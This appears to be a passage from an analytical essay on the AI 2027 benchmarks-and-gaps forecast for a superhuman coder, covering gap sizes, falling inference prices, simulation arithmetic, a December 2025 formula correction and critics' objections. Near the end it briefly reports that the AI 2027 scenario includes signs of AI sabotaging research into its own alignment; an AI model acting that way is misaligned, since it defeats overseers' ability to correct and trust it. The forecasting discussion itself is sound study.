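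Missing information can slow people down a great deal. Lifland and Jurkovic note that outsiders took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, or 7 to 13 months at Lifland's pace of three months per doubling. His median for specialization is 1.7 months. He points out that familiarity should matter less on long tasks, because there is time to learn the code. That is a good reason for a lower figure, provided the agent remembers what it has learned instead of starting every project with an empty memory.

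### Changing goals and teams of agents

FutureSearch's forecasters worried more about organisations than one would guess from their small figures. They argue in Lifland and Jurkovic's report that AI will have to weigh the preferences of dozens of people, which are hard to make out and keep changing. It will need memory to do this, and it must also understand the organisation's overall aims, which shift with new technology and business opportunities. In the batch example, the team that pays for computing wants faster training, the team preparing a product launch wants no failures, and which team should get priority may change from week to week.

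The forecasters gave these reasons under feedback loops and the catch-all gap, so FutureSearch's 2.4 months for specialization is only part of its estimate of how long AI would need to fit into an organisation.

Communication among agents, the difficulty Schwarz raised, could get worse as their number grows. A company with 200 engineers has about 20,000 possible pairs of colleagues, while the 6,000 agents it would need for a superhuman coder have about 18 million. Most pairs would never have to communicate, but someone has to group the agents and decide what each group should do. In Heumann's decompiling project, people did much of this organising, and the work split easily into separate pieces. Projects whose parts depend on one another would be a harder test.

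Relying on people also costs more when agents are fast. An agent that works 30 times as fast as an engineer loses 30 hours of an engineer's work for every hour it waits for an answer. If waiting takes up 5% of a project today, and the agent does everything else 30 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only

1 / (0.95/30 + 0.05) ≈ 12

To reach 30, the agent would have to ask fewer questions or find other useful work while it waits. Lifland thinks engineers can probably get around delays such as compiling code. A question that only a colleague can answer is harder to get around.

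### Trials with an organisation's own work

Epoch AI's trials are the closest available test of these abilities, because the tasks require models to gather context and use tools as its staff do. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, to automate his own job. AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. When Hong ran the latest trials in November 2026, the best models met most of the requirements but still passed none of the tasks.

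It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from missing context. The models got about as much background as a new employee, so they might have failed because they lacked information or because they used it badly. DesignVerse found that agents often failed to use a company's existing code even though they could read it, which suggests the second problem is real. Epoch could separate the two causes by running each task twice, once with the usual background and once with all the relevant messages and documents.

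The forecasters' small figures apply to a much more capable AI, so none of this refutes them. But the figures for specialization depend almost entirely on the expectation that general ability will solve the problem, and by late 2026 it had not.

### What the target leaves out

A superhuman coder doesn't have to choose research directions, but Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first one to be at least as good at this as the median researcher at a leading company. Lifland guesses it would be at roughly the 80th percentile, with a 20% chance that it equals or beats the best researcher.

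The target is also met once one company has the system internally, even if no one else can use it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that companies' internal models will be between a week and six months ahead of their public ones. They subtract this lead from the forecast because the benchmark data come from public models.

They mention adoption lag only as an example of a slowdown that a forecaster might add after the gaps, and give no figure for it. Leaving it out makes little difference to the date of the milestone, which depends on whether the company *could* run enough agents, so a company that had them but hesitated to use them would still count. Adoption matters more before then, because the forecast includes AI speeding up research along the way, and that can't happen at a company until its staff rely on AI.

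### From falling prices to months

The cost-and-speed gap has more data behind it. If the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *F* is

*t* = ln *F* / ln *r*

A 30-fold fall takes about 10 months at 50-fold a year, and 18 months at tenfold a year.

The higher rate comes from Epoch AI, which measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. The results ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For trends that began in 2024, the median was 200-fold, but Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

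Lifland thought costs might fall even faster for a superhuman coder. Epoch's prices are per token (a short piece of text a model reads or writes), so they leave out savings from using fewer tokens. On RE-Bench, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the old version's performance at about a tenth of the cost after four months, a rate of decline of a thousandfold a year. He discounted this jump as unusually large. His range of 10-fold to 10,000-fold a year implies that a 30-fold fall takes between 0.35 and 1.5 years. He then widened this estimate, mostly because cheaper models are not always faster.

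Jurkovic compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, a similarly capable model released about a year and a half later at 1/100 to 1/200 of the price. He described this as a tenfold fall in price per year, though it works out to 22-fold to 34-fold. He also expected that the first AI with the other abilities would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before it cost less than an engineer. At tenfold a year, that would take one to two years. His median estimate is only six months, perhaps because he thought companies might never let costs get that high.

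FutureSearch expected prices to fall about tenfold a year, and Schwarz gives this as the reason for its longer gap. The arithmetic fits, because moving from 50-fold to tenfold adds about seven months to a 30-fold fall, the same as the difference between the medians. FutureSearch's written reasoning is less consistent. It includes three cases:

- a 30-fold fall at 50-fold a year, which takes about 10 months
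- a 180-fold improvement at tenfold a year, for an AI that starts at human cost but is already five times as fast as people, which takes 27 months (FutureSearch gives 29)
- a 900-fold improvement at tenfold a year, which takes about three years

The published median of 13.5 months is much closer to the first case, which uses a price trend that FutureSearch did not expect to continue.

### The December 2025 correction

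In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note saying that Lifland had mistakenly reasoned about speed and cost, when the milestone is about speed and the number of copies.

The corrected version converts both into parallel labour, the number of workers at ordinary speed who could get the same amount done. One worker who is 30 times as fast is worth more than 30 ordinary workers, because some steps in a job have to follow others. The correction assumes that such a worker is worth 30², or 900. Thirty times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, are then equivalent to an increase of

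30 × 30² = 27,000

The time this takes depends on the data. On RE-Bench, the newer Claude used a tenth of the tokens and so finished ten times sooner, at the same cost per second. That is a 100-fold increase in parallel labour every four months, or a millionfold a year:

ln 27,000 / ln 1,000,000 ≈ 0.74 years

For Epoch's data, the correction assumes that the price per token falls 30-fold in nine months while speed doubles. Each copy then produces twice as many tokens per second, so the same budget pays for only 15 times as many copies. Parallel labour grows by a factor of 15 × 2² = 60 every nine months, so a 27,000-fold increase takes 1.87 years.

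Lifland did not combine the two results. Their geometric mean is 14 months, twice his published median and almost the same as FutureSearch's. Correcting the mistake therefore removes most of the disagreement about this gap by moving his estimate toward FutureSearch's.

### Price trends since the forecast

Later estimates are mostly well below 50-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute the difference from Epoch's earlier result partly to counting all the tokens a model uses, because newer models often cost less per token but write far more of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but acknowledges that the 2025 price data are not ideal evidence for models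 that reason at length.

The newest estimate, from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), is slightly higher, with prices falling 13-fold a year on benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Prices fall fastest, at 75-fold a year, when AI has just reached a new level of ability, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

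This pattern matters because the gap starts only once AI can do the work as cheaply as a person. If the first capable AI is 10 to 100 times too expensive, as Jurkovic expected, the steepest fall in price will happen before the gap begins.

The correction's method also works with the newer figures. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of *c* each year and AI finishes it *s* times faster, a fixed budget pays for *c*/*s* times as many copies. Parallel labour therefore grows by (*c*/*s*) × *s*², or simply *c* × *s*:

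| Data | Yearly fall in cost (*c*) | Yearly rise in speed (*s*) | Time for a 27,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 years |
| Epoch's 2025 prices, as Lifland used them | 93 | 2.5 | 1.9 years |
| FrontierMath, April to December 2025 | 5 | 25 | 2.1 years |
| Roodman and Bye | 13 | 2.5 (assumed) | 2.9 years |
| FutureSearch's expected trend | 10 | 2.5 (assumed) | 3.2 years |

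The FrontierMath row uses an example from Epoch AI. o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of this set of very hard mathematics problems, and eight months later GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same. The cost fell only threefold, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. The speed in the table is calculated as if both models write at the same rate, and would be lower if GPT-5.2 is slower.

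All the rows based on 2025 or 2026 data give about two years or more, compared with Lifland's median of 6.9 months. If the AI were already five times as fast as people at the start of the gap, and a fifth of the cost, the fourth row would fall from 2.9 years to 2.0.

The wait could also be longer. Benchmark questions are much shorter than software projects, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, even though the quality-adjusted price per token had. Market prices may also be a poor guide to what an AI company pays to run its own models. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that token prices fell sharply in the months before October, and sees this as a possible sign of weaker demand. A price drop caused by weaker demand doesn't reduce the computing power an agent needs. Gundlach and colleagues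 tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

### Copies and speed in late 2026

Larger budgets can make up for some of this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Five per cent of that is $2 billion, which at a company with 200 research engineers would pay for 30 agents per engineer, or 6,000 in all, at about $330,000 each a year. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so that budget would cover about 260 output tokens a second for each agent around the clock, excluding the cost of input tokens. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 60 a second.

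Hardware should not limit the number of copies either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, based on leading models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run at least 165,000 agents on 5% of its share.

Speed is harder to buy. Customers can make the model 2.5 times as fast by paying double per token (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). By the correction's measure, that increases parallel labour by only a quarter, because each copy costs five times as much per second. If customers could repeat this trade, a 30-fold increase in speed would multiply the price per token by about 13, but no company offers anything close to that. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, mostly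 on specialised chips.

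## From gap sizes to a date, and how wide the range is

Once a forecaster has sized all seven gaps, the months of progress still have to become a calendar date. Lifland and Jurkovic do this with a simulation that repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a date for the saturation of RE-Bench from the forecaster's interval.
2. Draw a size for each gap and add up the seven sizes, in 2024-months.
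3. Start at the saturation date and move forward one day at a time, counting each day's AI progress, until the count reaches the total. A day counts for more when AI is speeding up research, and for less once growth in computing power and staff slows down.
4. Subtract the lead of companies' internal models over their public ones, which has a median of 1.2 months.

Each run produces one date for the superhuman coder, and the forecaster's median and 80% interval come from the full set of dates.

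### Drawing the gaps

For every gap except the time-horizon gap, the program needs only the two ends of the forecaster's interval. If the interval runs from *L* to *U* and has median *m*, a draw is

gap = *m* × e^(σ*z*), where σ = ln(*U*/*L*) / 2.56

Here *z* is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Lifland's interval for the cost and speed gap is 1 to 48 months, so σ is about 1.5. When *z* is 0, the gap is 6.9 months, his median. When *z* is 1.28, the gap is 48 months, and a tenth of draws are higher than that.

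The program draws the seven values of *z* with a correlation of 0.7, because Lifland and Jurkovic think that if one ability turns out to be hard for AI to acquire, the others probably will too. For example, if a run draws 48 months for cost and speed, the median for Lifland's feedback gap in that run is about 25 months instead of his usual 6. A short draw for one gap lowers the medians for the others, so some runs have seven short gaps and others have seven long ones.

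The 0.7 is a judgement. AI has not yet crossed these gaps, so nobody has a record of whether they tend to be long or short together.

### One run by hand

A run with every input at its median shows how the arithmetic works. Lifland's seven medians, in the order of the milestones, add up to three and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace:

18 + 3 + 6 + 1.4 + 1.7 + 6.9 + 5.5 = 42.5 months

Jurkovic's gap estimates add up to 32.6 months and FutureSearch's to 74.6. The simulation uses geometric means for every gap except the first, which lowers FutureSearch's total to about 59 months and halves its difference from Lifland's.

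The next input is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI's help. Jurkovic guessed that software progress would be 5 to 60% faster at saturation than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. The geometric mean of 5 and 60% is 17%, a multiplier of 1.17. Jurkovic and Lifland reasoned that an AI at saturation might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that limited computing power for experiments might reduce this to a 15% gain in software progress.

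Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier when a superhuman coder arrives is 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's is 5.5, with an interval from 2 to 20. Both medians are higher than the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave as their best guess in the companion forecast.

AI progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that software and computing power each contributed half of AI progress in 2024. If *v* is the multiplier, overall progress therefore goes at

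pace = (*v* + 1) / 2

A multiplier of 8.5 makes AI progress as a whole 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

Between saturation and the superhuman coder, the multiplier rises with the share of the total that AI has covered. In the original code, it grows by the same percentage for every month of progress. If *v*₀ is the multiplier at the start, *v*₁ the multiplier at the end and *G* the sum of the gaps, the calendar time is

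*T* = 2*G* × [1 − ln((1 + *v*₁)/(1 + *v*₀)) / ln(*v*₁/*v*₀)]

With Lifland's medians, this gives about 22 months. The first half of the progress takes almost 15 months and the second half only 7, because AI is helping much more by then.

Lifland's median date for saturation is around the start of 2027. Adding 22 months and subtracting the internal lead gives October 2028, two months before the published median.

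The help from AI has a large effect on this date. titotal found that switching off this help delayed Lifland's median by about four years. The hand calculation gives a smaller difference of 20 months, partly because it leaves out what happens after 2028.

### The slowdown later in the decade

Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI companies to have trouble increasing their spending on training as quickly after 2028, so the simulation halves the growth of computing power from 2029. They also expected companies to add researchers more slowly if there was no superhuman coder by about 2028, so it also halves the part of software progress that comes from people.

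The second change needs an assumption about how AI and human researchers combine. If AI multiplies what people do, halving the human contribution halves everything. If AI adds its own separate contribution, only the human part shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic take the geometric mean of the two results. With a multiplier of 3, software progress would fall to 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the simulation uses

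√(1.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.94

When computing power grows at half its earlier rate, the overall pace falls from 2 to about 1.2. If AI gave no help, the pace would fall to 0.5, and each remaining month of progress would take two calendar months.

The hand calculation for Lifland ends just before this slowdown, but larger gaps would extend into it. With Lifland's multiplier and a January 2027 start, FutureSearch's 74.6 months would take about 38 months without the slowdown and 46 with it, if both changes begin in January 2029. The slowdown therefore delays late dates without affecting early ones, which makes the forecast more lopsided.

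### The mistake in the speed-up formula

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that the code had exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. The multiplier includes a baseline of 1, which represents research without any help from AI. Lifland had meant to leave the baseline alone and increase only the part above it:

*v* = 1 + (*v*₀ − 1) × ((*v*₁ − 1)/(*v*₀ − 1))^*x*

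Here *x* is the share of the total progress completed so far. The code left out the subtraction and applied the growth to the whole multiplier:

*v* = *v*₀ × (*v*₁/*v*₀)^*x*

Both formulas start and end at the same values, so the error affects only the middle. These are the results for Lifland's medians:

| Share of progress completed | Multiplier, original code | Overall pace | Multiplier, intended formula | Overall pace |
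|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 25% | 1.92 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 3.16 | 2.08 | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| 75% | 5.18 | 3.09 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 4.75 | 8.5 | 4.75 |

With the intended formula, the calendar time is

*T* = *G* × [1 − ln((1 + *v*₁)/(1 + *v*₀)) / ln((*v*₁ − 1)/(*v*₀ − 1))]

Lifland's 42.5 months then take about 26 calendar months instead of 22. The next table gives the same calculation for all three forecasts. It uses Lifland's multiplier for FutureSearch and ignores the slowdown:

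| Forecaster | Sum of medians | Calendar months, original code | Calendar months, intended formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 42.5 | 22 | 26 |
| Jurkovic | 32.6 | 19 | 22 |
| FutureSearch | 74.6 | 38 | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic say the error moved their model's median by about nine months, more than twice the difference in Lifland's row. The group's December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, explains that the larger figure comes from the simpler time-horizon model. That model covers about 60 months of progress, all of it subject to the formula, and starts from a multiplier of 1.1. Putting those numbers into the two equations gives about 31 and 39 calendar months, a difference of nearly eight. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the forecaster enters the saturation date directly, so the error affects only the months after it.

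### Running the formula backwards

titotal exposed the problem by running the simulation into the past. The unit of progress is a month at the 2024 pace, which makes sense for earlier years too, so the formula should also give reasonable multipliers for 2022 or 2023. Instead it gave multipliers below 1. By definition that is impossible unless AI tools were slowing researchers down. The backward run implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI help made software progress only 3 to 30% faster.

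titotal also calculated what it would take to make the original formula fit. If the multiplier was 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in early 2025, a superhuman coder would speed up software research by only about 17%, so the forecast would lose nearly all of its acceleration.

The intended formula can't fall below 1, however far back it runs. To test it further, the group collected six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had sped up research, and the formula roughly matched them. This is a weak test because the estimates came from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with their organisation. It therefore compares the formula with its makers' opinions, not with measurements of how fast research went.

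The correction also changed how well the time-horizon model fitted METR's past data. titotal had found that the version with accelerating growth in time horizons fitted badly and that the version with steady growth fitted somewhat better. After the correction, the accelerating version fitted well, while the steady version fitted the earliest models less well than before. The group admits that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. It also admits that a check would have revealed the error.

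titotal had a broader complaint, that the formula had little justification, and the correction only partly deals with it. Lifland chose the intended version because he thought that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. That is plausible, but it is still an intuition, and it determines how much AI helps during most of the run.

### Long tails

The intervals for individual gaps are very wide. This table divides the top of each interval by the bottom:

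| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 72 | 125 | 28 |
| Engineering complexity | 36 | 36 | 14 |
| Feedback loops | 56 | 36 | 34 |
| Parallel projects | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Specialization | 12 | 20 | 9 |
| Cost and speed | 48 | 36 | 8 |
| Other difficulties | 30 | 36 | 29 |

For every gap with a median of three months or more, the top of Lifland's and Jurkovic's ranges is at least 30 times the bottom. FutureSearch expects longer delays but is usually more confident about their length. For example, its range for the cost and speed gap starts at 4.5 months, while Lifland's and Jurkovic's both start at one month.

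In a distribution this wide and lopsided, no single number is typical. Lifland's cost-and-speed gap has three different "middles":

- The most likely single value, where the curve peaks, is about 0.7 months.
- The median is 6.9 months.
- The mean is almost 22 months.

More than three-quarters of draws are below the mean, and a tenth are above four years. For the six gaps with lognormal distributions, Lifland's medians add up to 24.5 months and his means to about 68 months.

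### Why the medians don't add up

Means always add up, but medians usually don't. Suppose there are two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. The median of each is 3 months, so the sum of the medians is 6. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12, 18

The middle value is 10 months, not 6. A single 9-month gap makes the total long, so the total is short only if both gaps are fairly short. Adding more gaps makes it more likely that at least one will be very long.

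If the two gaps always have the same length, the only possible totals are 2, 6 and 18 months. The median is 6 again, but each extreme now happens a third of the time instead of a ninth. Correlation therefore brings the median of the total closer to the sum of the gaps' medians, and makes very short and very long totals more common.

Lifland and Jurkovic's correlation of 0.7 is between these two cases. If Lifland's time-horizon gap also followed a lognormal distribution, the median of his total would be roughly 52 months, about ten months more than the sum of his medians. The 80% interval for the total would run from about nine months to 25 years.

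With a total of 52 months, the original code gives about 27 calendar months instead of 22, so the hand calculation came close to the published median partly by luck. AI Futures Project also warns in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that a run with median inputs can give a date quite different from the median of all runs.

The gap between the two can go in either direction. In the time-horizon model, the amount of progress required is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. The group's reply to titotal explains that uncertainty in those two inputs makes the median of the product slightly lower than the product of the medians. The two methods gave similar dates in that model.

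### The published dates

These are the forecasts for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
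| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | – | – |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row includes each forecaster's adjustments for anything the models leave out.

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, well before the December 2028 median Lifland got from the benchmarks-and-gaps model. But 2027 was still the most likely single year in his forecast, even though the milestone would probably come later. This is because the distribution has a long tail of later dates, which puts its median after its peak.

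The distinction between the most likely year and the median confused many readers. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year it gave in 2025 with the medians it gave later, which made its change of view look larger than it was.

The peak is also a poor guide to how a forecast responds to its assumptions. When titotal removed AI's help with its own development, the median of Lifland's distribution moved by four years but the peak stayed put. titotal suspected that the gaps determine where the peak falls. This makes sense, since the most likely value of each gap is so small. In the runs near the peak, AI crosses the gaps quickly and has little time to speed up its own development.

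### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised both models a month after publication, following suggestions from Peter Johnson, another critic. His median from the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030. He ran 5,000 simulations to measure the effect of each change:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 8 months later |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 4 months later |
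| New forecast of growth in computing power | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast time-horizon growth accelerates | 1 month later |
| Acceleration more likely at longer time horizons | 1 month earlier |
| Software's share of AI progress raised from 50% to 55% | 3 months earlier |

The individual effects add up to 13 months, but the combined revision moved the median by 15. Lifland warned that these effects were not exact to within a month or two.

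The largest change is in how faster research affects progress. In the April version, doubling the speed of software research doubled the speed of software progress for as long as the speedup lasted. In the revised version, researchers must double their total effort to date for each equal step of progress. If they have put in one unit of effort so far, the next step takes one more unit, the one after takes two, and the one after that takes four. AI can still speed up the work, but the rising difficulty offsets some of the gain.

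Raising software's share of progress by five percentage points makes the median date a quarter of a year earlier, because AI can speed up software research but not the supply of computing power. Allowing for uncertainty about that share makes the date later.

titotal welcomed some of the revision, including the uncertainty about accelerating growth, but thought that it added many new equations without checking the model against past data. It also didn't correct the speed-up formula, so even the March 2030 median is somewhat too early by Lifland's own assumptions.

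In the time-horizon model, the revision and the corrected formula together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group calls this change substantial but normal for such a new field, and notes that 30% is still high enough to prepare for. Both points are reasonable, but the median moved more than two years within eight months, mostly because the equations changed and not because of new evidence about AI. That is a good reason not to put much weight on any particular median.

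### Uncertainty within and between forecasts

The forecasters disagree by much less than the uncertainty each of them reports. Their April medians from the benchmarks-and-gaps model span five years, from 2027 to 2032. Lifland's 80% interval spans at least 25 years, and Jurkovic's spans 19.

The same is true of the gaps. FutureSearch's total is 2.3 times Jurkovic's, using the published medians, but the top of Lifland's interval for his own total is about 33 times the bottom, by the rough calculation above. Even on feedback loops, FutureSearch's median is well inside Lifland's interval, so he considers FutureSearch's answer quite possible, though not the most probable.

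The difference between the medians still matters to anyone planning around a single date. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same interval for saturation, so the four-year difference between their medians must come from later in the simulation, mainly from the gaps. Jurkovic's date is earlier partly because he expected saturation sooner and gave it a much narrower range.

Neither kind of spread covers mistakes shared by all the forecasts. All three used the same list of gaps, the same way of combining them and the same faulty speed-up formula. The fault made all their dates too early, so comparing the dates could not have revealed it. The intervals are also calculated as if the model's structure were correct. titotal argued that they severely understate the real uncertainty despite their width, and the group agreed "to some extent".

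The forecasters tried to allow for such problems in their all-things-considered dates. These are about a year later than the benchmarks-and-gaps medians for Jurkovic and FutureSearch, and one to two years later for Lifland. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland chose a later date because the model might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or leave out important factors, and because other methods generally pointed to longer timelines. The errors found later support his caution.

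FutureSearch sees government intervention as a further source of delay. Its *AI 2027* says that a slower path would give the US government much more time to act, and that this might turn out to be the most important consideration of all. The company's published date can't fully reflect this, because all the forecasts assume that no government deliberately slows AI down. Since governments might step in, the real chance of a superhuman coder by a given year should be lower than these forecasts imply.

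Jurkovic's overall interval ends in 2040, four years earlier than his interval from the benchmarks-and-gaps model, even though his overall median is later. He may have given some weight to the time-horizon model, where his interval ends in 2033. Combining two models can narrow a forecast this way, but these two use much of the same METR data and the same speed-up formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

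The models also influenced the forecasts of people who built and used them. In late 2024, Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave shorter forecasts than he had expected. He takes AGI to mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later, from 2027 to 2028, and said the benchmarks-and-gaps argument was the main reason. He added that the argument had probably convinced him because recent events, such as slower gains from the first stage of training, had already shaped his intuitions.

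## Can missing abilities be listed and sized in advance?

Anyone who relies on a benchmarks-and-gaps forecast has to accept four premises:

1. Forecasters can name the missing abilities beforehand.
2. They can estimate how long AI will take to acquire each ability, even for systems that do not exist yet.
3. AI acquires the abilities in sequence, so the months add up.
4. Dividing a forecast into more parts makes it better.

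Critics have challenged each of these, and the forecasters answered many of the objections in public.

### Naming the missing abilities

An early critic of AI 2027 argued that this way of forecasting has a bad record because people are not good at judging what a task requires, so they discover new gaps whenever AI closes the ones on a list. The critic also complained that Lifland and Jurkovic's list left out coming up with new ideas, the missing ability that people discuss most. Some abilities, such as judgements that depend on context, might be impossible to benchmark.

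Lifland replied that new ideas don't seem very necessary for a superhuman coder, and that AI could already produce them to some extent. He is right that they matter less here, because the milestone covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. As for the bad record, he thought it had usually been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI far from general intelligence. But he accepted chess as a warning, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master it. Chess weakens his main reply, because it wasn't obvious that a machine could master the game while still far from general intelligence until computers had done so.

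The AI 2027 group's list of missing abilities grew during the project. Lifland told AXRP that when they began writing, Kokotajlo felt AI was already very good at everything except "long-horizon agency", the ability to make progress on a task over many steps, and that companies mainly had to train AI to do that. About a year later, the timelines forecast listed seven gaps.

The group has since discussed several obstacles that have no gap of their own in the April 2025 list:

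| Obstacle | Closest gap in the list | What the gap's description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Specialization | Whether AI keeps what it learns on one project for the next |
| Data efficiency | Specialization | How many examples AI needs to learn something new |
| Judgement | Feedback loops | Whether AI can tell its good work from its bad work |
| Alignment | None | Whether AI tries to do what the company wants |

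The group had thought of some of these by April 2025. One of the scenario's authors points out in a comment for the AI Futures Project that continual learning arrives in the scenario in early 2027. The scenario also includes alignment problems, including signs that AI is sabotaging research into its own alignment. The timelines forecast has no milestone for either, so a reader can't tell how many months the forecasters allowed for them.

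The list can cover some abilities it doesn't name because its milestones describe results, not the abilities behind them. To meet the specialization milestone, AI must work on a leading company's actual projects. If that requires continual learning, the milestone already includes it. But leaving an ability out can make the estimate of the gap's size less reliable. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a small gap here partly because extra training for a particular use is usually quick, and that reason doesn't hold if AI first needs a new way of learning.

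Alignment is harder to list as a missing ability. A company might have AI that could do all of its coding but not trust it with the work. The definition of a superhuman coder is unclear on whether such a system would count.

### Whether the list always gets longer

The software engineer Steve Newman made a similar argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He cited Hofstadter's law, a joke among programmers that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. He thought building superintelligence would be so complex that a short list of milestones was likely to miss much of the difficulty.

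One of the AI 2027 authors accepted this as a reasonable criticism. If forecasters estimate dates much as people plan projects, they probably share the planners' bias towards early dates. But another member of the group replied that correcting for this bias would have made his past forecasts worse. Over the previous three years, he had moved his median for AGI from around 2060 to about 2031, partly because AI kept doing better on benchmarks and in practice than he had predicted.

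In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's*, Newman agreed that this history was valid evidence against him but offered another explanation for it. As AI improves, people see more of the details that separate it from general intelligence. They count the details AI has mastered and conclude that progress is fast, but there are probably just as many left that nobody has noticed yet. Newman admitted that his only real evidence for this was the difference between benchmark scores and practical usefulness.

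Both sides could be right, because a forecaster can leave abilities off the list and also underestimate how fast AI acquires the ones on it. The first error makes the forecast date too early, and the second makes it too late. In the years before 2025, the second error seems to have been larger.

Benchmark results alone won't settle the argument. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. But a forecaster can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how far AI still has to go. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company whose founders expect automation to take longer.

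### Sizing gaps for AI that does not exist

titotal's objection to the gap sizes, that nobody can validate a guess about future technology, comes from a standard in physics. Before people act on a model, titotal wants strong theoretical reasons for it or a good match with existing data, and thinks this one has neither.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that more testing against data would be better. They said that it wasn't yet feasible for a model that included all the important factors, and that any forecast of AGI has to rely on some intuitive estimates. titotal's own analysis supports them on the last point. To show how many futures are compatible with METR's data, titotal drew six curves for the 80% time horizon and noted when each would meet the forecasters' requirements for a superhuman coder:

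| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
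| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on the group's own blog.

A forecaster who extrapolates a benchmark trend without adding time for gaps still has to guess how far the trend must go. One reader of the critique preferred METR's trend because it is independent of anyone's intuitions, and suggested that AI research would be automated once AI could complete a year-long project. Another reader replied that this assumes a lot, because METR's tasks are well specified and come with tests, and a time horizon based on writing or graphic design would follow a drastically different curve.

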